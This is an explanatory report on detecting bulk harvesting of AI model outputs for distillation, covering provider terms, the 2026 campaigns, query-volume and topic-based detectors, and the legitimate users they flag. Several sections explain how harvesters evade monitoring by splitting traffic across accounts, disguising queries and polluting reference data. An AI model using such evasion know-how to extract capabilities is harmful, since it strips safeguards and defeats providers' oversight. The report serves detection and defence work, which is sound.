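# Detecting bulk collection of AI model outputs from usage patterns, and the legitimate users such detection flags

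## What harvesting is and what a provider can observe

Harvesting is the bulk collection of an AI model's outputs to train another model, without permission from the first model's provider. Providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their models through chat windows and through APIs, which let a customer's program send queries and receive answers automatically. Anyone with access can save the answers. In February 2026 all three companies said that others had harvested their models' outputs, according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) by the newsletter writer Uren. In April a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running such campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Providers now search their traffic for harvesting, but a researcher testing a model, or a business running one over its documents, can produce traffic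 that looks much the same.

### Distillation

Harvested outputs are used for distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the teacher is a large model that solves school mathematics well, and the student is a small one that does not. The developer collects a few thousand problems, one of which asks what twelve pens cost if three cost £2. The teacher replies that twelve pens make four groups of three at £2 each, so the total is £8. The developer stores each problem with the teacher's reply, then adjusts the student's parameters until it assigns high probability to those replies. For problems x₁, x₂, … and replies y₁, y₂, …, training lowers the sum of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the student assigns to reply yᵢ given problem xᵢ. With enough pairs, the student also gets better at problems outside the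 set.

Most of the value in the pen example is in the working rather than the answer of £8, so harvesters want a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, counts collecting these steps among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller versions that cost less to run or fit on a phone. A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations or the probabilities it assigns to each word, while a harvester usually has only the text. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the student's capability then depends partly on how many outputs the harvester can obtain. Because harvesters need many outputs, a provider can look for signs of bulk collection.

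### Permission and purpose

Distillation is not improper in itself. Three US security agencies described the technique as legitimate when they accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in September 2026. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and called distillation neutral and widely used, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation becomes harvesting when the provider's terms of service don't permit it.

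Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give customers ownership of their outputs, but forbid them to use the service to train competing models unless Anthropic expressly approves. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also forbid developing models that compete with the service. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* has a similar ban, subject to a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business Terms* specify two exceptions. Customers may train models that classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute them, and may fine-tune OpenAI's own models.

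Whether a customer breaks these rules depends on what it does with the outputs afterwards. Suppose two companies send identical requests, each asking a model to summarise the same 50,000 news articles. One trains a summarisation tool on the results, which Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists as a permitted use. The other adds the summaries to the training data of a general-purpose chatbot, which the same page prohibits. The page also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which on a literal reading would cover the summarisation tool too, so a customer acting in good faith could be unsure whether its use is permitted.

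The restrictions exist partly because of competition and partly because of dangerous capabilities. A provider trains its model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, and runs separate classifiers that block such exchanges. The text a harvester collects does not include the classifiers, and a harvester who asks only about mathematics and code will collect few refusals for the student to imitate. The student can therefore acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a student may keep strong coding abilities, which are useful for cyberattacks, but learn little or none of the teacher's safety training.

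Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning carries over from one domain to another. The company describes no experiment, gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the conclusion, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. If the finding holds, a provider trying to protect itself would have to watch for bulk requests about subjects such as algebra as well as questions about pathogens.

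The same report defines illicit distillation as an industrial-scale, covert and unauthorised campaign to extract a model's capabilities in order to replicate them in another model. Harvesting is broader and includes a customer who pays under its own name and quietly trains a rival model on a modest number of outputs. The parts of Anthropic's definition differ in how visible they are to a provider. A provider can measure scale by counting requests. Covertness leaves traces such as false identities and stolen cards, and authorisation depends on the provider's own contracts. Replication happens on someone else's computers after the outputs have left, so it doesn't appear in the provider's logs.

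### What the logs contain

A provider usually has the text of each query and answer and the time of each request, so it can calculate how much an account sends per hour or week. It knows when the customer opened the account and how they pay. It also has network data, such as the IP address behind a request, and often some data about the device.

Each of these has played a part in a real investigation or warning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company's first public account of such campaigns, describes accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that the American agencies' September advisory includes new accounts that go straight to maximum usage among its warning signs.

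Payment and network data are the natural place to start, because one card paying for forty accounts needs little interpretation, but they are also the easiest evidence to disguise. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, starts from the case where a determined harvester has removed every identifying trace from these data, so the provider can't link the accounts and has only the queries to go on. Queries are harder to disguise, since a harvester who wants answers about mathematics has to ask about mathematics at some point.

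Even the record of queries can be incomplete. Some customers use services with zero data retention, meaning nobody stores the content, and Anthropic found one platform using such a service to hide what its users asked. When a relay forwards other people's requests through its own accounts, the provider can see the relay but not the people using it. Some harvesters send no queries themselves. According to the same report, the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had logged the conversations of people using Claude, Anthropic's model, through intermediaries. Those people weren't trying to collect training data, so the provider could not have detected that purpose in their queries.

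Sometimes the text does point to a purpose. Anthropic describes a pipeline run by operators affiliated with Alibaba that inserted the same instruction into every request, making Claude write out its reasoning between tags before it answered. That format is convenient for training data, and three million such requests a day is unusual. But the Frontier Model Forum cautions that every collection method it lists, including requests for written-out reasoning, also has benign uses, and that this makes detection a significant technical challenge. Anthropic reached a similar view about biological research that could serve medicine or weapons, concluding in its September report that a user's intent cannot be reliably identified in such highly technical areas.

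### From single queries to patterns

Anthropic illustrated the problem in February with a prompt resembling ones it had seen repeatedly. The prompt contained instructions to act as an expert data analyst who combines statistical rigour with knowledge of the field, and a request for insights backed by "complete and transparent reasoning". A retailer building a sales dashboard, a consultant, or a student with a spreadsheet might write the same thing. A reviewer who saw only this prompt could not tell whether the answer would be used in a business meeting or to train a model.

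A prompt that seems ordinary on its own looks different when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. A legitimate application, such as a dashboard, rarely needs to send queries in that pattern. The evidence is in the repetition and the relation between accounts, so a provider can find it only through an aggregate usage signal, meaning a measurement of many queries together.

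A traffic window is a batch of queries measured together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) assumes that the provider holds a reference set B of past legitimate queries and receives a new window T, which may come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service over a short period. A share ρ of the queries in T comes from a harvester. If ρ = 1, all of them do, and if ρ is between 0 and 1, the window also contains legitimate queries. A fixed program converts every query into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the detector compares the embeddings in T with those in B. The provider does not have to label individual queries as legitimate or harvested, which would be hard to do for a query like the data-analyst prompt.

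Anthropic's example contains all four of the signals on which detection mostly relies:

- Query volume, the number of requests that an account or group sends in a given time.
- Topical concentration, the degree to which those requests crowd into a few subjects.
- Templated prompts, whose wording stays fixed across requests while a few slots change.
- Coordination across accounts, meaning that several accounts act for one purpose, whether or not anything openly links them.

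### Unusual traffic, harvesting and the harvester's identity

A detector of the kind just described can show that a window of traffic differs from past traffic, but not whether harvesting caused the difference or who is responsible. Public discussion often treats these three findings as one, as in "we detected an attack by company X." In describing its investigators' work on its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic separates detection, investigation and attribution, and promises attribution only where the evidence allows.

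Statistics can establish whether traffic is unusual, but not much more. Khilar acknowledges that the monitor he built "detects coordinated topic shift, not extraction", and that its measurements make a customer benchmarking a model from ten accounts look like a distiller.

A provider needs evidence about purpose and permission to conclude that unusual traffic is harvesting. It can look for signs of the customer's purpose in the text, check whether the customer has an agreement that covers the use, or ask the customer. Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. An honest customer can answer such a request in an afternoon, but the provider can't treat the answer as proof because customers can lie.

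Identifying who is behind the requests takes yet another kind of evidence. In February Anthropic attributed one campaign to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and it checked the timing of another against the public product plans of the suspected source, MiniMax. Such evidence can also help establish purpose, since a company that trains rival models has an obvious use for the outputs, but it is not conclusive. According to Anthropic's September account, Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure for developing models, which may break the terms but is not the collection of training data. A provider may also be confident that it is looking at harvesting but not know who is responsible, because the requests come through a relay with several clients.

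It is hard to tell from a ban which of these questions the provider has answered. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access in China, so it can close an account there for evading the regional restriction without determining what the account was for.

### Four measures of a detector

Any detector will miss some harvesting and flag some legitimate customers. Suppose a provider examines 10,000 accounts over one week, and the true breakdown is as follows (the counts are invented).

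| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harvesting | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate is the share of harvesting cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags, 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harvesting, 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harvesting, 80 of 179, or about 45%.

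The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with precision. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that are flagged, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. In the table, more than half of the flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 1%. Precision is the relevant measure for an account holder who has just received a warning, because that account has already been flagged.

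The unit being counted also matters. The table counts accounts, while Khilar's monitor classifies each week of traffic as a whole, then lists a few accounts for review. Its target is for at most 1% of weeks without harvesting to trigger an alarm, or about one false alarm every two years. A detector that classified each account separately with the same 1% false-alarm rate would flag 99 innocent customers every week in the invented example.

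A provider watching live traffic cannot fill in such a table. It sees only the column totals, 179 accounts flagged and 9,821 not flagged. Investigation may sort the flagged accounts into harvesters and legitimate customers, but the 20 harvesters that detection missed remain hidden among 9,801 legitimate customers. Anthropic's two accounts of 2026 describe campaigns that the company caught, which belong in the top-left cell. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing beforehand which accounts are harvesting. Khilar did this by planting simulated campaigns in real chat logs and treating the original users as legitimate.

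## Query volume

Query volume is the simplest aggregate usage signal to calculate, because providers already count requests to bill for them and enforce limits. Deciding which count matters is harder. A collection campaign can spread an enormous number of queries across accounts that each have unremarkable volume, and some of the heaviest users of any AI service are ordinary businesses.

### Ways of measuring volume

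Suppose that K accounts send N requests between them over D days. N is the total volume, and the average rate per account per day is

r = N / (K × D).

If 100 accounts send 60,000 requests over 30 days, the daily rate per account, r, is 20. A provider can read any one account's daily rate from its logs. It can calculate a campaign's total requests, N, only after working out which accounts belong to the campaign, so investigators often learn the total at the end of a case, too late to help detect the campaign.

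Requests also differ in size, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used coding agents, programs in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop. In the median call, the model received about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. A school mathematics question might take 50 tokens and its worked answer 200. The coding call uses hundreds of times more tokens in total, but a harvester would get about the same amount of model-written text from either.

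Output tokens are therefore a better guide than total tokens to what a harvester can collect. They still don't distinguish harvesters from other customers, because some models produce long outputs for everyone. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of live traffic on Alibaba's cloud service, found that the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 produced before its answers could average four times the length of the answers.

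Growth since sign-up compares an account's current volume with its past volume, for instance by dividing this week's requests by those of its first week. Usage relative to plan divides what a customer sends by what its plan allows. Anthropic limits each customer organisation's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and lets a customer ask for higher limits once it uses at least half of its current ones. A growing business will therefore normally show high usage relative to plan before it can ask for more. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, new organisations may start with limits below the standard ones, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, and these limits rise as the organisation builds a history.

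The American agencies' advisory lists accounts that go straight to maximum usage as a warning sign. A researcher who opens an account to run one large test set may trigger it, and someone harvesting outputs can avoid it by increasing each account's usage at a normal customer's pace.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic's September report gives enough detail to calculate r for four operations. The table below also lists the operations for which the company left out the number of accounts or the duration. An exchange is one request with its reply.

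| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per day | Per account per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 | 92 | 1.6 million | about 470 |
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | 3 million | about 860 |
| Zhipu, cleaning of captured reasoning, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 77,000 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | 20,000 | about 13 |
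| Moonshot, relay of customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 30,000 | about 6 |
| Moonshot, all activity, May to July | over 23 million | not given | 92 | 250,000 | unknown |
| DeepSeek, July | over 12.1 million | not given | 14 | 860,000 | unknown |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | over 16 million | about 24,000 | not given | unknown | unknown |

These are the provider's own figures, and the account counts are approximate. The Alibaba figure of 3,500 accounts is for the peak, but Anthropic also describes a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second pool of unstated size. With 5,000 accounts, the average falls to about 330 exchanges per account per day. The Zhipu row covers only part of that company's activity. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, and if all of them went through the same 273 accounts, each account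 averaged about 1,100 a day.

The averages are also calculated as if every account was open for the whole period. Anthropic noted in February that when a provider bans one account in a large network, a new one takes its place. Many accounts therefore probably lasted only a few days. If each of Xiaomi's 1,500 accounts had been active for two of the twenty days, it would have sent about 130 requests on each of those days instead of 13. The low figures in the last column are best read as minimum averages for active accounts.

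Even so, query volumes vary widely. Zhipu's cleaning operation was about twice the size of Xiaomi's campaign in total and about twenty times its size per account. A campaign can also be larger in total but smaller per account. The three campaigns reported in February were together about twenty times as large as Zhipu's cleaning operation, but they averaged only about 670 exchanges per account over their whole length, against about 2,800 for Zhipu. Their daily rate per account was also lower than Zhipu's unless they lasted less than two and a half days, which is unlikely given that they used 24,000 accounts.

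A harvester chooses how many accounts to use, and can therefore choose r. An account in the Moonshot relay, which forwarded questions from Moonshot's own customers, made six requests a day, about as many as an office worker who occasionally consults a chatbot. The same 30,000 requests a day from a single new account would probably have attracted attention.

Khilar built this evasion into his experiment by giving each of his 50 planted accounts as many queries as a typical user sent that week, about 33, so volume alone could not reveal any of them. In the weeks he used for development, the methods that examined accounts one at a time detected the campaigns at most 1% of the time.

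### How much legitimate customers send

Providers sell bulk access as a product. In batch processing, a customer submits a file of requests and later collects all the replies together, at half the usual price. Anthropic's *Batch processing* sets the limit at 100,000 requests per batch and names large-scale evaluations and bulk content generation among the intended uses. Most Anthropic batches finish within an hour. OpenAI's *Batch API* allows 50,000 requests per batch and up to 2,000 batches an hour. Together those limits allow 100 million requests an hour, although a separate cap on queued prompt tokens would stop most customers well below that. Google's *Batch inference with Gemini* allows hundreds of thousands of requests in one batch.

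A customer who submits one full Anthropic batch sends more queries in an afternoon than the whole Moonshot relay sent in three days, and over a hundred times as many as an average Alibaba account sent on the peak day. This isn't suspicious in itself, since the customer is using the product as its documentation recommends.

Production traces, which record the requests on a live service, usually with the text removed, show how much customers actually send. Xiang and colleagues broke down the traffic on Alibaba's cloud by client, which could be an end user or an application, such as a chatbot, that serves many people. One small general-purpose model received 767 million requests in a month, and 29 of its 2,412 clients sent 90% of them. DeepSeek-R1 received 14 million requests in a week, and 10 of its 25,913 clients sent half of them. On average, that is roughly 800,000 requests a day for each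 of the 29 clients and 100,000 for each of the 10.

| Clients in Xiang and colleagues | Number | Average requests per client per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small general model, largest clients | 29 | about 790,000 |
| Small general model, all others | 2,383 | about 1,100 |
| DeepSeek-R1, largest clients | 10 | about 100,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all others | 25,903 | about 40 |

The rates are approximate because the calculation assumes that each client's share held steady (for the small model, Xiang and colleagues measured the shares over 48 hours), but they are far enough apart to be informative. At its peak, Alibaba's entire harvesting campaign sent about as much per day as four of the small model's largest clients. One of its accounts, at 470 a day, would have been less active than the small model's average minor client but about twelve times as active as DeepSeek-R1's. A provider that sets one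 threshold for all its models will get very different false-positive rates on each.

A provider could instead look for a jump in the service's total traffic, which would not require it to know which accounts belong together. However, Xiang and colleagues found that a few top clients cause most of the swings in total traffic. In one case, a burst on a Tuesday night coincided with a peak from a single large client. Bulk collection would therefore be only one possible cause of a jump on such a service.

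Usage is similarly uneven in a newer and much longer trace. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of one platform over the year to April 2026. Users averaged about 53 requests a day, but most sent few, while a small minority sent a great many to many different models. The heaviest users may be automated applications, proxy services or programs that route requests between models. Nixon and colleagues also saw many users of one popular model become active at the same time, and suggest that some customers may split their traffic over several accounts to stay under the platform's limits. The trace contains no prompts, so they could not check either explanation. If the second explanation is right, some customers spread their traffic across accounts for reasons unrelated to harvesting.

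Request speed is no better as a sign of bulk collection. Nixon and colleagues found that about half of repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second of the previous one, far faster than anyone types.

Coding agents have made high volume normal for individuals as well. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues collected, one instruction from a developer led to almost nine model calls on average, and a whole session to more than eighty. The busiest 1% of sessions each made over 1,100 calls. That is more than an average Alibaba account sent on the peak day, though a session can last several days. Anthropic reports that Alibaba targeted agentic tasks and software engineering, so some of its 151 million exchanges were presumably individual steps in an agent's work. There would then be far fewer separate tasks than exchanges.

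Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied agents on a larger scale, using a two-week sample of 11.7 million requests in 948,400 sessions on a commercial platform. The median session had two requests. The top 5% of sessions accounted for 56.1% of all requests, and the top 1%, about 9,500 sessions, had at least 250 requests each, close to the daily rate of a Zhipu account. Sessions that contained only tasks started by people produced 80% of the requests in the top 5%, so scheduled jobs do not explain most of this volume. The tasks that agents started on their own were lighter and spread fairly evenly over day and night, so round-the-clock activity, like high volume, is weak evidence of bulk collection.

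Suppose a provider flags every account that averages more than 500 requests a day. Based on the averages above, this rule would miss Zhipu's cleaning operation, Xiaomi and the Moonshot relay, and it would catch Alibaba near the peak but not on a typical day. It would also flag every customer who submits even one modest batch. Lowering the threshold to 10 would catch Xiaomi, but it would also flag a large share of the people who use a coding agent at work and would still miss the relay.

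### How few outputs are enough

A volume threshold is useful only if harvesters need more outputs than it allows. Khilar measured how much a student model gains from campaigns of different sizes by training SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 360 million parameters, on mathematics questions with worked answers. Before training, the student solved 3.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Its score rose by 7.5 percentage points with 1,000 queries, 10.4 with 3,000 and 15.9 with 10,000.

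The first thousand queries brought nearly half of the gain that ten thousand did. The next two thousand added about 1.5 points per thousand, and the last seven thousand added about 0.8 per thousand. A provider that cuts off a harvester after 1,000 answers is therefore too late to prevent much of the benefit. In Khilar's simulation, the 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, and his better detectors typically raised their first alarm on an undisguised campaign in the first week. By then the student had gained 8.8 points.

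Campaigns of this size are very small compared with those in the first table. At its peak, Alibaba sent 10,000 requests in about five minutes, and one of the largest clients of the small model on Alibaba's cloud would send that many in less than twenty minutes. A single Anthropic batch can hold ten times as many. At Claude Opus 5.5's batch price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, 10,000 questions of 100 tokens with answers of 300 tokens would cost $32.

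Daily request limits on new accounts do little to prevent small-scale collection. If a provider allows each new account L requests a day, a harvester who wants N outputs in D days needs at least N / (L × D) accounts. With a hypothetical limit of 100 requests a day, collecting ten thousand outputs in ten days would require ten accounts. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have required about 16,400 accounts, each reaching the limit every day for three months, so such a limit is a real obstacle to collection on that scale.

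It is unclear how well these numbers apply to a serious harvester. Khilar tested one student in this range, on one benchmark, with two random seeds. The answers came from an existing dataset, not a live teacher. On a test of 400 problems, a gain of 7.5 points is 30 more correct answers. Even after 10,000 queries, the student failed about four problems in five. DeepSeek-R1, at 671 billion parameters, is nearly 1,900 times as large as this student, and models so different in size may not learn at the same rate.

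The number of outputs needed seems to depend heavily on what the student model already knows. Khilar also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a slightly larger model that already had the mathematical skill. It gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and nothing more from 900. He concludes that it was learning the expected format of the answers, not the mathematics. A harvester may therefore need a few hundred outputs to bring out an ability the model already has, but many thousands to teach it a new one.

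In the reported campaigns, companies that wanted stronger general-purpose models collected millions of exchanges, but this may have been more than they needed. Not every exchange was a new training example, either. Zhipu used most of its 3 million exchanges to clean up outputs it had already captured. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation significantly improved areas such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it doesn't say how many fewer.

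In a narrow and dangerous domain, low-volume collection is the main concern. Suppose a provider wants to stop anyone from collecting 1,000 answers about a hazardous laboratory technique. Whether 1,000 would be enough is unknown, since results from school mathematics are a poor guide to virology. Someone with 100 accounts could collect that many in a month if each account asked one such question every three days. No threshold on an account's overall volume could catch this without flagging nearly everyone, and a threshold of 1,000 total requests for any group of accounts would flag most businesses.

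The provider could instead count only requests about the domain. Far fewer customers ask about one laboratory technique in bulk than use the service in bulk, so the threshold could be much lower for the same number of false alarms. The provider would have to sort requests by subject and count them across groups of accounts as well as for single ones. The count would also miss part of the danger if Anthropic is right that a student model can become more capable in biology from collected exchanges that hardly mention biology.

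## Topical concentration

To detect topical concentration, a provider must classify its customers' requests by subject. In February, Anthropic listed "massive volume concentrated in a few areas" among the hallmarks of a distillation attack. In the same announcement, it said that DeepSeek's distillation campaign targeted reasoning "across diverse tasks", so some harvesters cover many subjects.

### Narrow accounts and unusual accounts

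Concentration can mean that an account's queries are narrow, so they resemble one another, or that they are unusual, so they are far from what customers normally ask. A provider can measure both by converting queries into embeddings. It measures narrowness by averaging the similarity over every pair of the account's queries, and unusualness by averaging their similarity to past queries from everyone else.

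How narrow an account's topics are is separate from how unusual its queries are. Suppose two people each send 300 queries to a general chatbot. One is a student who asks only about Python. Her queries resemble each other, but they also resemble thousands that other people send. The other is compiling a book of curiosities and asks about Armenian verse metres, the valves of marine diesel engines, the grading of ostrich leather and hundreds of other unrelated subjects. His queries have little in common with each other or with anyone else's.

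If a harvester sends school mathematics problems to a consumer chatbot, the queries are narrow in topic and also somewhat unusual, since only about 1.5% of the queries in Khilar's chat logs were school mathematics. Queries from a harvester who collects answers to a broad mix of everyday requests may be neither narrow nor unusual.

### An early detector for image models

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) built PRADA, an early general-purpose detector of model copying, and tested it on image classifiers. It compares each client's queries only with one another. For each new image, PRADA calculates the distance to the closest of the client's earlier images that the classifier put in the same class. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards the outliers and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test. The test produces a number W between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when the distances follow a bell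 curve. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold.

The copying attacks of the time started from a few real images and generated more by altering them in controlled steps. Their distances therefore spiked at certain values, while those of ordinary clients came close to a bell curve. On handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 caught every attack tested, with no false alarms. On road signs, the threshold had to drop to 0.87 to avoid false alarms, and PRADA then missed one attack in four. A threshold of 0.94 caught that attack too, but it also flagged many legitimate sequences of repeated photos of the same sign, taken from a car driving towards it. Juuti and colleagues concluded that the threshold has to suit the model and how people use it.

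*D-ADD* (2025) points out that PRADA assumes a malicious account mixes queries from clearly different sources. Some later attacks instead send ready-made pictures from a single collection, and PRADA is insensitive to them.

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong tested PRADA's original procedure on text. It flagged legitimate streams slightly more often than harvesting streams (51.6% versus 49.0%). The bell-curve pattern seen in images apparently does not hold for the meanings of sentences.

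### Comparing a window with past traffic

The detector that Liu, Guo and Dong propose tests whether the queries in a traffic window have the same overall distribution as past legitimate queries. It does not assume a normal distribution.

After converting the queries into embeddings, the detector draws a batch R from the provider's reference set of legitimate queries, with the same number of queries, n, as the window. To compare two embeddings x and y, it uses a similarity function called a kernel:

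k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel equals 1 when the embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them, ‖x − y‖, grows. The bandwidth σ controls how fast it falls. The detector starts from a bandwidth based on the median distance between legitimate queries, then averages the kernels for half, one, two and four times that value, so the result depends less on any single bandwidth.

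It then calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD², between the two batches:

MMD²(R, T) = [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(rᵢ, rⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(tᵢ, tⱼ) − [2 / n²] Σ k(rᵢ, tⱼ)

The first two sums run over all pairs with i ≠ j, and the third runs over all i and j. The first term is the average similarity between two legitimate queries. The second is the average similarity between two queries in the window, the measure of narrowness described above. The third is twice the average similarity between a legitimate query and one from the window, and is small when the window is unusual. If R and T come from the same mix of queries, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero.

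A simplified example shows how much narrowness and unusualness each contribute. Suppose past queries are split equally among ten subjects, and two queries have a similarity of 1 if they are on the same subject and 0 otherwise. Two random past queries then have an average similarity of 0.1.

| What the account asks about | Similarity within past traffic | Similarity within the account | Similarity between them | MMD² |
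|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The same ten subjects, equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ten subjects nobody else asks about | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| One of the ten usual subjects | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| One subject nobody else asks about | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The Python student (third row) scores more than four times as high as the compiler of curiosities (second row). Python is a popular subject, but the student scores high because hardly anyone asks only about Python. A business that uses a model for a single task scores high for the same reason.

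The detector sets its alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of results from 1,000 comparisons between pairs of legitimate batches. It then averages a new window's MMD² over 20 reference batches and flags the window if the average exceeds the threshold. The provider needs no examples of harvesting to set up the detector.

The measured false-positive rate was 0.3%, below the 5% expected from a threshold at the 95th percentile. This is probably because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while a window's score is an average of 20 comparisons and fluctuates less. When Liu and colleagues scored each window against only one reference batch, the false-positive rate rose to 5.3%.

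### Detection when harvesting is diluted

The experiment used fourteen pairs of query sets, each with one harvesting set and one normal set. One pair compared medical questions written to extract a model's knowledge with medicine-related questions from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Another compared reading-comprehension questions wrapped in an extraction template with the plain questions. In the other twelve, the harvesting queries came from Wikipedia text and the normal ones from sources such as film reviews and news. Each window held 1,500 queries.

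| Share of the window that is harvesting | Harvesting queries | Detection rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1,500 | 100% |
| 25% | 375 | 100% |
| 10% | 150 | 93.7% |
| 5% | 75 | 59.0% |

The average at 5% combines very different rates across pairs. The detector caught every such window in two pairs but only 4% of them in two others, where it had to distinguish sentences from Wikipedia from ordinary factual questions. It caught 46.7% for the medical pair, though this rate varied widely between repetitions.

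The steep fall follows from the formula. If a share ρ of the window is harvesting and the rest matches past traffic, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for harvesting alone. That is 1/100 of the full value at a 10% share and 1/400 at 5%. A larger window can compensate, because the chance differences between two legitimate batches shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the window size. If the harvester's share halves, the window therefore needs to be about four times as large.

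Detection is much less effective with small windows. When Liu and colleagues reduced the window from 1,500 queries to 100 on five of the pairs, detection fell from 74.4% to 1.2% with harvesting at 5% of queries, and from 93.6% to 4.8% with harvesting at 10%. A window of 100 still worked when at least half of its queries were harvesting.

The provider could examine one account at a time, since 100 queries are enough to recognise an account that does nothing but harvest. Even an account in the Moonshot relay, at six requests a day, would send that many in 17 days. But many innocent accounts cover as narrow a range of topics as the Python student's, and the experiment didn't include any real innocent accounts. Its legitimate windows were drawn at random from the same dataset as the reference, as if every customer asked about the same mix of subjects. The 0.3% false-positive rate therefore applies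 to samples of typical traffic, and the rate for individual customers could be far higher.

Pooling many accounts averages out their separate interests, but it also dilutes the harvester's queries. Khilar notes that 50 harvesting accounts would be 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. If each sends as many queries as a typical customer, they also account for 0.05% of the queries. That share is 200 times smaller than 10%, and the provider would need a window about 40,000 times as large to make it equally visible. If a 10% share is measured in a window of 1,500 queries, the larger window would be 60 million queries.

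A harvester can also choose queries that look more like normal traffic. Liu and colleagues tried two versions of this against a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70% with one and 78% with the other, but stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. The disguise also reduced the student's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Guessing would score about 50% on this task, so the student lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

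The detector also depends on a clean reference set, which a real provider may not have. When harvesting made up 1% of the reference set, detection at a 5% harvesting share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When harvesting made up 5% of the reference set, the detector flagged 62.7% of legitimate windows, because clean traffic no longer matched the reference. Alibaba's campaign lasted about three months, long enough for its queries to enter any reference set that the provider built from recent logs without removing them.

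### Drift and clusters in real traffic

Khilar ran the same kind of test on whole weeks of real WildChat conversations. He used a different embedding model and set the threshold from the eight preceding weeks, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. The actual rate was 11.6%. A provider running the test once a week would get about six false alarms a year instead of one every two years.

Khilar attributes the excess partly to drift. The mix of subjects changes from week to week, and some later weeks contained individual users more extreme than any in the calibration weeks. Users also cluster, since a homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems and one company's scripts can send similar prompts from several accounts. These effects make two real weeks differ more than two random samples from one dataset, which differ only by chance.

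Liu, Guo and Dong excluded both drift and clustering from their experiment by splitting each set of normal queries at random. They acknowledge that drift can make a reference set stale, and recommend recalibrating regularly. Khilar recalibrated every week and still got more than eleven times the intended number of false alarms. The experiments also used different window sizes and thresholds, so drift and clustering may not explain the whole gap. But Khilar's figure is the better guide to live traffic, because he tested on actual weeks of legitimate use.

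A larger window does not solve this problem, because it reduces only the chance differences between batches. If customers asked about different things this week, a window of 60 million queries will just measure that change more precisely.

The signal persisted in real traffic. At the threshold Khilar had set in advance, the test caught 60% of simulated campaigns that used a set of generated mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, he chose the threshold afterwards so that exactly 1% of legitimate windows would trigger it, and the test caught 58%. However, a provider can't know that threshold until the week is over.

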